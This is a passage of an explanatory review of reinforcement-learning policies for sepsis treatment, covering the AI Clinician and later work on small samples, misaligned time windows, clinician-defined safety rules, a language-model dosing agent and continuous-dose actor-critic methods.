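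The reply also claimed that the AI Clinician does not recommend treatments that physicians rarely gave. In 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

### Rare treatments that look good by chance

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, and searched for states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than physicians gave. They used the learned model to simulate how a patient's stay would continue from those states under the policy, then compared the simulations with the medical notes.

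One of these states had nearly normal measurements apart from a slightly raised white-cell count. It occurred 632 times in the training data. Physicians' most common choice, made 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination that physicians had chosen six times.

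A woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery passed through this state. Radiology notes had mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs, and her physicians had already reduced or stopped both treatments. She went home in good condition on the fifth day after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, risking more fluid in her lungs when her blood pressure did not clearly need support. This is close to the mistake Jeter and colleagues had feared, although the policy came from a replica of the AI Clinician, not the original.

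The algorithm recommended the rare treatment because all six patients who had received it survived, while 13 of the 161 on the common treatment died. It in effect compared 100% survival with 92%, without accounting for the number of patients behind each figure. If the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

The problem grows when the algorithm can choose among many rare treatments. Suppose that 80% of patients in some state survive whatever dose they receive. Six patients on one rare dose all survive with a probability of $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$. If there are ten rare doses, each given to six patients, the probability that at least one of them has a perfect record is

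$$1 - (1 - 0.8^6)^{10} \approx 0.95$$

The usual dose, given to about 150 patients, will show a survival rate close to the true 80%. The algorithm will therefore almost always find some rare dose that appears better than the usual one, even though dose has no effect on survival.

Ji and colleagues found that the sample sizes in this example are realistic. They examined the 100 states where physicians had chosen the recommended action least often. On average, that action occurred 6.4 times per state, or 1.5% of the time, while physicians' most common action occurred 154.5 times. If the true survival rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 16 percentage points for 6.4 patients and 3 points for 154.5. These 100 states make up 26.2% of the transitions in the training data.

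The AI Clinician's filter removed only treatments with fewer than five observations, so a treatment with six passed. These counts are hard to reconcile with the assurance that the system avoids rare decisions.

Chance can make a small dose look good as easily as a large one, but it raises vasopressor use here because physicians' most common choice was no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states. An error from zero can only raise the dose. Of the 25 possible actions, 20 include a vasopressor, so choosing at random would on average give the drug in 80 of the 100 states and a large dose in 40. The policy recommended the drug in 87 and a large dose in 49. The comparison is rough, because the filter had removed some actions in each state, but the policy's preference for vasopressors in these states is not much stronger than random choice would produce.

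A "large" dose in this analysis is one in the upper half of nonzero doses, which begins at about 0.2 µg/kg/min under the AI Clinician's limits, well below the 0.5 and 0.75 cutoffs. Small samples can explain why the policy gave the drug to people who didn't need it, but Ji and colleagues say only that small samples "may be linked" to the high doses.

### Simulated patients who go home on the drug

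The AI Clinician's policy came from a table of transition probabilities, so errors in the table carried over into the doses. The simulated stays showed some of these errors. In two of the five simulations for the bypass patient, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. In practice, physicians would first wean her off it and watch her for a while.

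Other simulated patients showed the same pattern. Among all simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% had the patient still on a vasopressor at the end and 31.2% on a large dose, compared with 4.9% and 2.6% in the training records.

The policies recommended more than physicians gave partly because of how the released code ended patients' records. It kept at most 20 four-hour steps per patient, and many patients were still in the unit when that window closed. To give them an outcome, the code added an artificial final step that led straight to survival or death at 90 days. Ji and colleagues showed that this distorts the table of transition probabilities. For example, if 100 steps in a cluster record a high dose, the window might close right after ten of them, with those patients alive at 90 days. The table then gives every patient in that cluster on that dose a 10% chance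 of immediate success, even on the first day of shock, because it doesn't record how much time has passed. The policy maximizes expected reward in this table, so it assigns a high value to doses that appear to lead straight to survival.

Komorowski and colleagues had tested the table by simulating stays under physicians' own treatment. They reported that the simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, close to the 14.42 in the records. But when Ji and colleagues plotted the distributions, they differed. The recorded lengths formed a bell shape, while the number of simulated stays fell steadily as length increased, with too many short stays.

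Closing the window early can't explain all of the 52.8%. Of the 1,714 survivors whose records the code cut off early, only 10.3% were on a vasopressor at the time, and 5.6% were on a large dose. Recording the highest dose in each step probably contributes, because a patient who came off the drug early in the last four hours still counts as on it. A policy that gives more vasopressor throughout will also have more simulated patients on the drug at the end.

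The simulated patients also responded unrealistically to treatment. A vasopressor raises blood pressure within half an hour, but in the bypass patient's simulations her pressure hardly changed in the next step. In one simulation, it did not rise until two steps after she received 0.675 µg/kg/min. If the drug has so little effect on blood pressure in the model, low blood pressure does not reliably predict when the policy will use it.

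### Decisions to stop treatment

Physicians may stop a vasopressor because a patient is dying and the family has agreed to end intensive treatment. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that such decisions are common but were missing from their training data. Their policies chose among nine actions every hour. For patients who later died, the policies recommended vasopressors in a growing share of states as death approached. Physicians gave vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and physicians' use dropped rapidly in the last ten hours.

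To check whether their method had caused this difference, the researchers changed how training sampled the records, replaced the learning algorithm, and tried giving the drug only if a set share of several networks recommended it. The difference remained each time. They concluded that it does not show that physicians treat patients badly, because the reward is based on the patient's outcome and doesn't account for a decision to let the patient die without further intervention. These policies used one-hour steps, so the coarse four-hour step can't be the cause here.

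When the records omit decisions of this kind, stopping the drug can also look lethal. Suppose 40 patients on a vasopressor are in the same recorded state. Physicians continue the drug for 30, and 15 die. They stop it for the other ten, whose families have chosen comfort care, and all ten die. Recorded mortality is 50% with the drug and 100% without it. An algorithm will learn to continue the drug, even though physicians stopped it because those patients already had a poor prognosis.

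The bias can also run toward less treatment, as it did in the policies of Gottesman and colleagues, which favored minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Which error prevails in a given patient state probably depends on how many of the deaths in that state followed a decision to stop treatment.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also allow that some patients at high risk of death could benefit from more frequent vasopressors. Their data cannot distinguish such a benefit from the effect of stopping treatment, because they do not show which patients were still receiving full care at each hour.

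The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove patients who had moved to comfort care by excluding anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it when the record ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule misses patients who die more slowly. Ji and colleagues also read the notes of a man with lung cancer who moved to comfort care 12 days after his record ended and died shortly afterwards. His death still counted against the treatment he had received in the first days. In the model, all five of his simulated stays ended with him alive at 90 days, although neither fluids nor vasopressors could have treated the tumor.

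### Pairing a dose with the wrong blood pressure

Four-hour steps can hide brief emergencies. Later work also found an error in the order of events, which would remain even with perfectly recorded doses.

Shengpu Tang and three colleagues described a timing problem in npj Digital Medicine in May 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, researchers usually cut each record into windows and pair the measurements from a window with the dose given in the same window. Those measurements can be summarized only after the window ends, when the dose has already acted, so the policy learns to choose a dose from numbers that the dose helped to produce.

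The imaginary woman from the earlier examples can illustrate this, with a third window added to her record and exact doses in place of levels:

| Window | Average MAP (mmHg) | Dose in this window (µg/kg/min) | Dose in the next window (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.10 | not yet known |

Her physician saw a MAP of 56 and doubled the dose from 0.10 to 0.20, then saw 66 and lowered it to 0.10. Pairing each MAP with the dose in the next window preserves these decisions. Pairing it with the dose in the same window instead matches 56 with 0.10 and 66 with 0.20, so a policy that imitates these pairs gives less drug when her pressure is low than when it has reached the target.

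Testing does not reveal the mistake if researchers prepare the test records in the same way. The policy again receives measurements that already reflect the dose, which makes the recorded dose easier to predict and can raise the policy's score. At the bedside, the policy must recommend a dose before the window ends, so it does not have those measurements.

According to Emory University, 80% of the papers the team examined had this flaw, including earlier work by Tang. Policies trained on misaligned data would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, such policies did not change mortality. Correcting the alignment lowered simulated mortality by 8–10%, but no patient has yet benefited from the correction. The university does not specify whether the decrease is in percentage points or relative to the original mortality.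 If mortality started at 20%, a decrease in percentage points would bring it to 10–12%, and a relative decrease would bring it to about 18%.

Misalignment can explain recommendations that make no sense for the patient's current blood pressure, but the errors go in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why a policy uses more vasopressor than physicians.

The danger was already known by 2026. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* had described it in 2020, along with a remedy. When a treatment began partway through an hourly window, the researchers ended the window at that moment and moved any later measurements into the next one. They called this step rare in reinforcement learning but necessary.

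### Shorter windows and natural timing

Shorter windows bring the measurements closer to the decision. They also split the same patients' stays into more decisions, which can make the learned policy less stable and its evaluation noisier. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested this trade-off with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, and paired each state with the dose in the following window.

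The researchers trained the policies in two ways, both of which kept them from choosing actions that physicians rarely took in similar states. One used a fixed estimate of the physician policy, calculated from the most similar patient states in the data. The other used a neural network to learn the physician policy. Policies with different step lengths, such as one hour and eight hours, are normally tested on different data, so the researchers also tested every policy on records divided into steps of each of the four lengths.

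With the fixed estimate, the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall, by a small margin. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every patient survives, and physicians scored 94.1. On test records with one-hour steps, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 (95% confidence interval 94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4). The four-hour policy scored 97.6, but its estimate had an effective sample size of only about 26 patients. On test records with four-hour steps, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Results from the neural-network version were less stable, and no policy was consistently best.

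This is weak evidence for any particular step length. Sun and Tang also report that, even with correct pairing and shorter steps, the policies' treatment choices differed substantially from those of clinicians.

Correct pairing can introduce another error, which *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measured in MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. Staff who raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading took a median of 14 minutes to do so, so the reading and the response usually fall in the same window. Pairing the response with measurements from the previous window then leaves out the reading that prompted it, and the high glucose appears to follow the extra insulin. This reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs, and longer windows made it more common.

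Vasopressors should be at least as vulnerable, because nurses adjust them in response to pressure readings that can change within minutes. Suppose a patient's MAP falls from 70 to 50 mmHg at 10:00, the nurse raises the norepinephrine rate at 10:05, and the pressure soon recovers. If the windows run from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, the dose is paired either with the earlier window's MAP of about 70 or with its own window's average, which the recovery has pulled back up. Either way, the data show a higher dose for a patient with normal pressure and omit the reading of 50 that the nurse acted on.

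To measure the effect of such distortions, the resampling study generated records from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, trained three algorithms on them, and tested the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. An evaluation based only on the resampled records did not reveal this and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

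The simulator may exaggerate the damage. It set the time between decisions at random, from ten minutes to two hours, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Still, the result is a concern for most of the field, because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that the researchers reviewed had resampled their data, and only one had explicitly modeled irregular intervals. The researchers recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions and giving the algorithm the length of each one.

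## 2020–2022: safety rules tied to the patient's condition

The early studies judged a policy mainly by how far its doses were from physicians' doses. That distance does not show whether a dose would harm the patient, because physicians also make mistakes. From 2020, safety engineers at the University of York and clinicians working with them listed treatments that would be dangerous for a particular patient and counted how often a policy recommended them. Their first rule compared each dose with the patient's previous dose, and later rules compared it with the patient's blood pressure.

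### Sudden changes in dose

The first policies chose each dose from the patient's current state, and their training did not discourage large jumps from the previous dose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) criticized such jumps because staff raise and lower vasopressors gradually. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a dose change affects the patient almost at once. A sharp cut can cause hypotension, and a sharp increase can cause hypertension or disturb the heart's rhythm. Fluids act over hours, so the researchers left them out of their safety rule.

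Jia and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-III, much like the one in Raghu's second paper, and tested it on 2,160 patients. It chose among the usual five vasopressor levels, each represented by its median dose: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 or 0.786 µg/kg/min. They defined a sudden major change as the largest one possible, 0.786 µg/kg/min, which meant going from no drug to the top level or back. They then counted the patients who had at least one such change between consecutive steps.

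Physicians made such a jump in dose in 57 patients (2.6%), while the learned policy recommended one in 756 (35%). The policy also recommended a vasopressor in 38% of steps, whereas physicians gave one in 15%. More frequent use creates more opportunities for jumps, but probably explains only part of the thirteenfold difference.

The count of sudden changes can include gradual increases, because each four-hour step keeps only the highest rate. Suppose a nurse starts norepinephrine at 0.05 at 8:00 and adds 0.05 every 20 minutes until the rate reaches 0.50 at 11:00. The record shows no drug in one step and level 4 in the next, which counts as a sudden change of 0.786, even though the rate never rose by more than 0.05 at a time and never exceeded 0.50. Some of the physicians' 57 cases may have been gradual increases like this one.

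The policy's jumps in dose are also hypothetical, because its recommendations were for states that the physicians' doses had produced. A patient who had received the policy's doses would have passed through different states.

### Training against sudden changes

Jia and colleagues then made two changes to the training. They added the change from the previous dose to the patient's state, so that the network could take it into account. They also added a penalty to the loss, the error that training tries to minimize:

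$$\lambda \max(|\Delta| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A jump from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the limit by 0.036, so the penalty is 0.036λ. A jump from level 1 (0.04) to level 4 (0.786) is a change of only 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted as a sudden change. A policy could therefore avoid both the penalty and the count by recommending 0.04 before moving to the top level. The researchers' plots show smaller changes overall after retraining, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, but the researchers reported counts only for changes of the full 0.786.

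It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed, because Jia and colleagues tested it only in combination with the extra input. Training adjusts a network in small steps that lower the loss. A small step usually leaves the recommended dose unchanged, so the penalty as printed has almost no influence on the direction of those steps. Unless the released code applies the penalty differently, the extra input may account for most of the effect.

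| | Patients with a sudden major change | Steps with a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| First policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Retrained policy | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

Retraining cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%, but that number was still three times the physicians'. The policy's estimated advantage over physicians also fell, from 3.74 points to 0.91. Much of the first policy's advantage probably came from abrupt, rarely tried treatments that looked good by chance, as in Ji and colleagues' rebuilt AI Clinician. The other possibility is that gradual dosing does lead to more deaths.

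In a follow-up, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues placed the rule within a broader safety analysis. They mapped how a hospital would use the system, with a doctor choosing doses before seeing the recommendation and then making the final decision. They looked for hazards in this workflow and assembled their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. British regulators require safety cases in the nuclear, rail and defense industries. Their detailed evidence concerned only sudden changes of vasopressor dose.

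### Four hazards chosen by clinicians

A limit on dose changes applies regardless of why the dose changed, but a patient whose MAP has just fallen to 40 mmHg may need a rapid increase. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore wrote rules that include blood pressure and applied them to the AI Clinician. The team included safety engineers from York and several of the AI Clinician's developers, among them Komorowski.

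The idea of adding safety rules came from Yan Jia, who noticed that the AI Clinician had no built-in rules against obviously dangerous decisions, according to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Festor and Komorowski. Clinicians can agree that some doses are far too small or far too large, even though nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient. The clinicians on the team listed cases of extreme underdosing and overdosing of both drugs and refined the list over several rounds. They could include only hazards that they could identify from the hospital records.

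The table lists the four rules and physicians' record on each. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Unsafe treatment | Decisions in this condition | Unsafe decisions by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
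| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 L of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

A fixed dose limit treats a patient with a MAP of 50 mmHg the same as one with a MAP of 100 when both receive 0.6 µg/kg/min. The first patient's organs are short of blood, and the pressure might fall further without the drug. The second patient's MAP is 35 mmHg above the usual target, so a nurse would normally be lowering the rate. Yet both doses are unsafe under a limit of 0.5 and allowed under a limit of 0.75. A rule that forbids doses above 0.5 only when MAP exceeds 95 applies to the second patient but not the first.

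Festor and colleagues used a dose cutoff of 0.65, so their rule would not flag the second patient at 0.6 but would flag the same patient at 0.7. Choosing a dose threshold is still difficult when the rule includes blood pressure. For the first patient, the rules treat 0.6 as acceptable, and they treat giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid as unsafe.

### The AI Clinician and physicians compared

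The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than physicians on three of the hazards: untreated low pressure, too much vasopressor and too much fluid. On too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. It did not do significantly worse on any hazard. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of blood-pressure cutoffs because clinicians do not agree on what counts as low or high pressure. They charted the AI Clinician's rate for each hazard but gave exact figures only for the totals.

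The study may have found no difference for too little fluid because only 661 decisions met the condition. The other results are probably less certain than they look, because the statistical test treats every decision as independent, although many come from the same patient and a patient's successive hours tend to be similar.

Across all 984,269 decisions, physicians broke at least one rule 21,489 times (2.2%), and the AI Clinician did so 20,079 times (2.0%). About 73% of the physicians' total came from leaving low blood pressure untreated. A policy that gives vasopressors more often than physicians, as the AI Clinician does, will tend to make that error less often, whether or not its doses are well chosen. Too much vasopressor accounted for only about one in seven of the physicians' unsafe decisions. The AI Clinician's lower total is therefore weak evidence that it gives fewer excessive doses.

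The physicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have broken two rules at once, or one of the published figures may contain an error.

Many of the physicians' unsafe decisions may have been reasonable. They left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with low lactate and little organ failure, perhaps because those patients seemed well otherwise. They gave high doses at high pressure more often to the sickest patients. Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left some of these patients on a high dose by mistake after their pressure recovered. But physicians sometimes want a high pressure, for example to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries after a brain hemorrhage.

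The data probably also include some dying patients whose physicians had decided not to treat low blood pressure, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Each such case raises the physicians' count of rule-breaking decisions and makes the AI Clinician look safer by comparison. Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients did worse after decisions that broke the rules, because they had no reliable way to estimate what another treatment would have done.

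### What the penalties changed

When Festor and colleagues retrained the policy, they kept the reward for survival but subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision broke one of the four rules. They used trial and error to find a penalty large enough to change the policy.

The penalty lowers the value of an unsafe dose but does not forbid it. Suppose that for a patient with a MAP of 100 mmHg, the algorithm assigns 70 points to a dose of 0.70 µg/kg/min and 60 points to a dose of 0.10. Without the penalty, the policy recommends 0.70. If the penalty lowers the value of 0.70 to 40 points, the policy recommends 0.10 instead. But if the algorithm had assigned only 35 points to 0.10, the policy would still recommend 0.70.

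The retrained policy still broke a rule 18,929 times (1.9%). It had 12% fewer violations than physicians, the comparison that Festor and colleagues emphasize, but only about 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. It improved significantly on the original for three of the four hazards and did not differ significantly on the fourth.

It also recommended low vasopressor doses more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated. A policy can count as safer under these rules while giving vasopressors to more patients.

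Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. The retrained policy had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for physicians. Some of the drop would occur even if survival stayed the same, because the new reward subtracts points for unsafe decisions. The estimates are also hard to believe. If the AI Clinician's original reward scale still applied, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died and 0 would mean that half did, about three times the hospital mortality in the earlier studies. These estimates cannot show whether the rules increased deaths, reduced them or made no difference.

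### The same rules applied to a language-model agent

By 2026, researchers outside the original team were using two of the hazards as a safety test. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SepsisAgent, a language model that recommends both drugs. It proposes several treatments, runs each through a simulator trained on patient records, and uses the predicted responses to choose one.

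Wu and colleagues tested SepsisAgent on 725 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, along with other language models and earlier reinforcement-learning policies. Extreme underdosing meant a MAP below 55 mmHg with no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Extreme overdosing meant a MAP above 95 mmHg with a vasopressor at the highest of the five levels. The table compares SepsisAgent with physicians, the AI Clinician, a network like the one Raghu and colleagues built, and OpenAI's general-purpose model o3.

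| Decisions by | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| Raghu-style network | 0.67% | 1.01% |
| o3 alone | 0.72% | 1.57% |
| o3 with the simulator and guideline rules | 0.09% | 0.24% |
| SepsisAgent | 0.08% | 0.14% |

The AI Clinician recommended vasopressor overdoses about 12 times as often as physicians gave them, whereas Festor and colleagues found that it did so less often. It also did worse than physicians on underdosing. The policy's overdosing rate must have changed much more between the two datasets than the physicians' rate, which was similar in both, at 0.30% (2,986 of 984,269 decisions) in the earlier data and 0.19% in the newer data.

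Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Wu and colleagues used newer records, from MIMIC-IV, and replaced the 0.65 cutoff with a top dose level. If that level began near 0.45, as in MIMIC-III, the rule would include more doses. Earlier experiments with random starting points also showed that rebuilding such a policy can substantially change its recommendations. The AI Clinician was safer than physicians on the most relevant vasopressor hazard in one study and far more dangerous in the other, so the earlier result doesn't show that the design is safe in general.

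SepsisAgent had the lowest overdosing and underdosing rates in the table, but its overdosing rate was only slightly below that of physicians. Stays in the data averaged about 12 steps, so 725 stays contain roughly 8,400 decisions. The rates therefore correspond to about 12 overdoses for SepsisAgent and 16 for physicians. The difference in underdosing is larger, with about 7 underdoses for SepsisAgent and 29 for physicians.

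Wu and colleagues did not train the model on the two unsafe-action rules, which makes the test fairer than if they had. But the test was not fully independent, because training penalized breaches of treatment guidelines, and one guideline was to start a vasopressor if MAP stayed below 65 mmHg after fluid. A model that follows this guideline will seldom leave a patient with a MAP of 50 mmHg untreated.

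When the researchers gave three general-purpose models the simulator but no guidelines, overdosing rose from 2.18% to 2.87% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 1.57% to 1.72% for o3, and marginally for Gemini-3-Flash. The models tended to choose treatments that the simulator predicted would raise blood pressure quickly, and gave too little weight to later harm. Guideline rules in the instructions reduced overdosing to 1.60% for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.24% for o3.

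Four people trained in emergency medicine, two of them doctors, checked the failures in a sample of 241 stays. The three models with the simulator recommended an overdose at least once in 7% to 10% of stays, and SepsisAgent did so in two stays (0.8%).

### Hazards nobody listed

These rules cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down and could find in the records. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of hazards "may appear arbitrary", and they name several they left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The list has also varied over time. The University of York's project web page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, while the published study has four.

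These rules leave obvious gaps for vasopressors. They would all allow a patient with a MAP of 80 mmHg to have her dose raised from 0.05 to 1.0 µg/kg/min in one step, although few physicians would do this. Neither overdosing rule applies because her MAP is below 95 mmHg, and the move from level 1 to level 4 falls just short of the limit that Jia and colleagues set on sudden changes. The rules also miss a patient with a normal MAP whose fingers are losing their blood supply after days on a high dose.

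Sharp cutoffs create a further problem. A patient on 2 µg/kg/min with a MAP of 94 passes the test, and the same patient at 96 fails. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graded cost instead, which starts at a MAP of 85 and grows with the pressure:

$$c = \min\left(2,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{MAP} - 85}{10}\right)\right)$$

The cost is 0.9 at a MAP of 94 and 1.1 at 96, so a small difference in pressure changes it only slightly. For the two patients on a vasopressor dose of 0.6, the cost is 0 at a MAP of 50 and 1.5 at 100. Similar terms cover high lactate, low urine output and low blood oxygen. But the pressure term does not include the dose, so it adds the same cost for a patient with a naturally high MAP and no vasopressor as for one whose MAP is high because of the drug.

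*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate and separately measures whether a policy increases treatment when the patient gets worse. The second measure could reveal a policy that keeps the dose low while the patient deteriorates. Neither measure would catch the jump to 1.0 in the patient with a MAP of 80 if her lactate stayed low, but a fixed dose limit of 0.75 would count it as unsafe at any blood pressure.

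## 2022–2024: continuous doses and the count of unsafe ones

Researchers can count doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min only if a policy gives its doses as numbers, which the five-level policies do not. In 2022, two groups published policies that could choose any dose within a range. One recommended large vasopressor doses less often than physicians gave them, and the other chose larger doses of some vasopressors. In 2024, Fang, Liu and Gong found that a policy of this kind exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min more than three times as often as physicians did.

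### An actor and a critic

Q-learning compares the values of 25 actions and picks the highest, but it can't compare every possible dose in a continuous range. Huang and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks together. The *critic* estimates the return from a patient's state and a dose, as $Q(s,a)$ did in the earlier policies. The *actor* takes only the state and gives one dose of each drug. The method is "deterministic" because the same state always leads to the same dose.

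The critic learns from the hospital records. For each recorded step, training moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the dose that the actor would give in the next state. At the last step of a stay the target is just the reward $r$. The actor learns from the critic. Training adjusts it to maximize the critic's average estimate over the recorded states:

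$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s, \mu(s))\right]$$

The program calculates whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor's dose to raise that estimate. The actor learns from patient outcomes only through the critic, so any error in the critic's estimates leads to errors in the doses.

Huang and colleagues trained both networks on data from 19,633 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. They used 38 measurements per four-hour step, which another network compressed, and kept at most 21 steps per patient. The actor could recommend any dose within what they call a "safety range", but they do not give the range's upper limit.

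Their reward came from SOFA, the organ-failure score, at the current step and the next:

$$r_t = -0.25\tanh(\text{SOFA}_t - 6) - 0.2\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t)$$

The first term is positive below a score of 6 and negative above it, the second rewards a drop in the score, and no term accounts for death. The reward is −0.25 + 0.40 = 0.15 when a patient's score falls from 10 to 8 and −0.25 when it stays at 10.

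SOFA also counts the vasopressor itself. In the version then in use, norepinephrine adds three points at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and four points at any higher dose, whereas low blood pressure without a vasopressor adds one. A reward based on this score therefore does little to directly discourage very large doses. Starting the drug can lower the reward, but increasing the dose from 0.2 to 2.0 µg/kg/min does not, unless the increase harms another organ that the score measures.

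### How the actor reaches the edge of its range

For the imaginary woman in the earlier examples, a small error in the critic can produce a very large dose. In this example, physicians gave patients in her state 0.10, 0.20 or 0.50 µg/kg/min, and the average returns were 50, 51 and 54. The differences may be due to chance. A critic that fits a straight line through these points values a dose $d$ at $49 + 10d$. If the dose range ends at 2.0 µg/kg/min, the critic's estimate there is 69, although no similar patient ever received such a dose and the true value in this example is 30.

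The slope is positive everywhere, so each round of training raises the actor's dose slightly until the dose reaches 2.0. The critic's error then spreads to earlier decisions. The target for the woman's previous step now contains 0.99 × 69 = 68.3, instead of the 0.99 × 54 = 53.5 that the best dose in the records would have given, so whatever dose she received at that step looks about 15 points better than it should.

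Offline learning never corrects its estimate of a dose's value if the records contain no outcome for that dose in that patient state. The AI Clinician's filter required five observations of a treatment. DDPG has no such filter, and most doses in a continuous range have never been given to a similar patient.

Confounding by severity can just as easily make the slope negative, and the actor then moves the dose to zero. Huang and colleagues mention underdosing of critically ill patients as a weakness that ordinary DDPG shares with earlier methods. If the slope changes sign from one state to the next, a policy trained this way could plausibly recommend the maximum dose in the first and no drug in the second.

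### Keeping the actor near physicians' doses

To prevent such errors, Huang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the critic's estimate when they trained the actor. It grows with the squared distance between the actor's dose and the physician's dose $a$:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s,\mu(s)) - \lambda\,(a - \mu(s))^2\right]$$

With the straight-line critic above and $\lambda = 50$, the best dose changes from 2.0 to $a + 10/(2 \times 50) = a + 0.1$. If the physician gave 0.20, the actor recommends 0.30. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the critic more influence, and at $\lambda = 5$ the actor would recommend 1.20.

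They penalized the difference between the actor's dose for the coming step and the physician's dose in the current one. This was partly to stop the actor from copying physicians and partly to discourage abrupt changes, the danger that Jia and colleagues had tried to reduce. The penalty probably works less well for the second purpose, because none of the 38 listed measurements is the vasopressor dose. Unless the compressed state contains some other trace of it, the actor's recommendation cannot depend on the dose the patient is already receiving. If half of the patients with the same measurements are on 0.05 and half are on 0.60, the penalty is smallest when the actor recommends the average, 0.325, which would suddenly change every patient's dose by 0.275.

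The final model also included three features of a revised algorithm called twin delayed DDPG. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, so if they value a dose of 2.0 at 69 and 40, the target uses 40. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds random noise to the actor's dose when calculating the target, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. Taking the lower estimate helps only when the critics disagree, and that estimate is still too high if both have learned the same false slope from the same records.

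With these changes, the policy's vasopressor doses resembled physicians' doses. It recommended no vasopressor slightly more often than physicians did and large doses less often, and its average dose rose with the SOFA score. It almost always recommended some fluid, and it recommended more than physicians gave.

It is hard to tell whether patients would have done better under the new policy. Weighted importance sampling needs the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose, and that probability is zero if the policy always gives 0.31 and the recorded dose is 0.30. Huang and colleagues instead used the *direct method*, which averages the critic's estimate of the policy's first dose over all patients. This can overrate the policy, because training moves the actor towards doses that the critic overrates, and the same critic then supplies the score. The woman's dose of 2.0, for example,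 would count as 69 in the average instead of 30.

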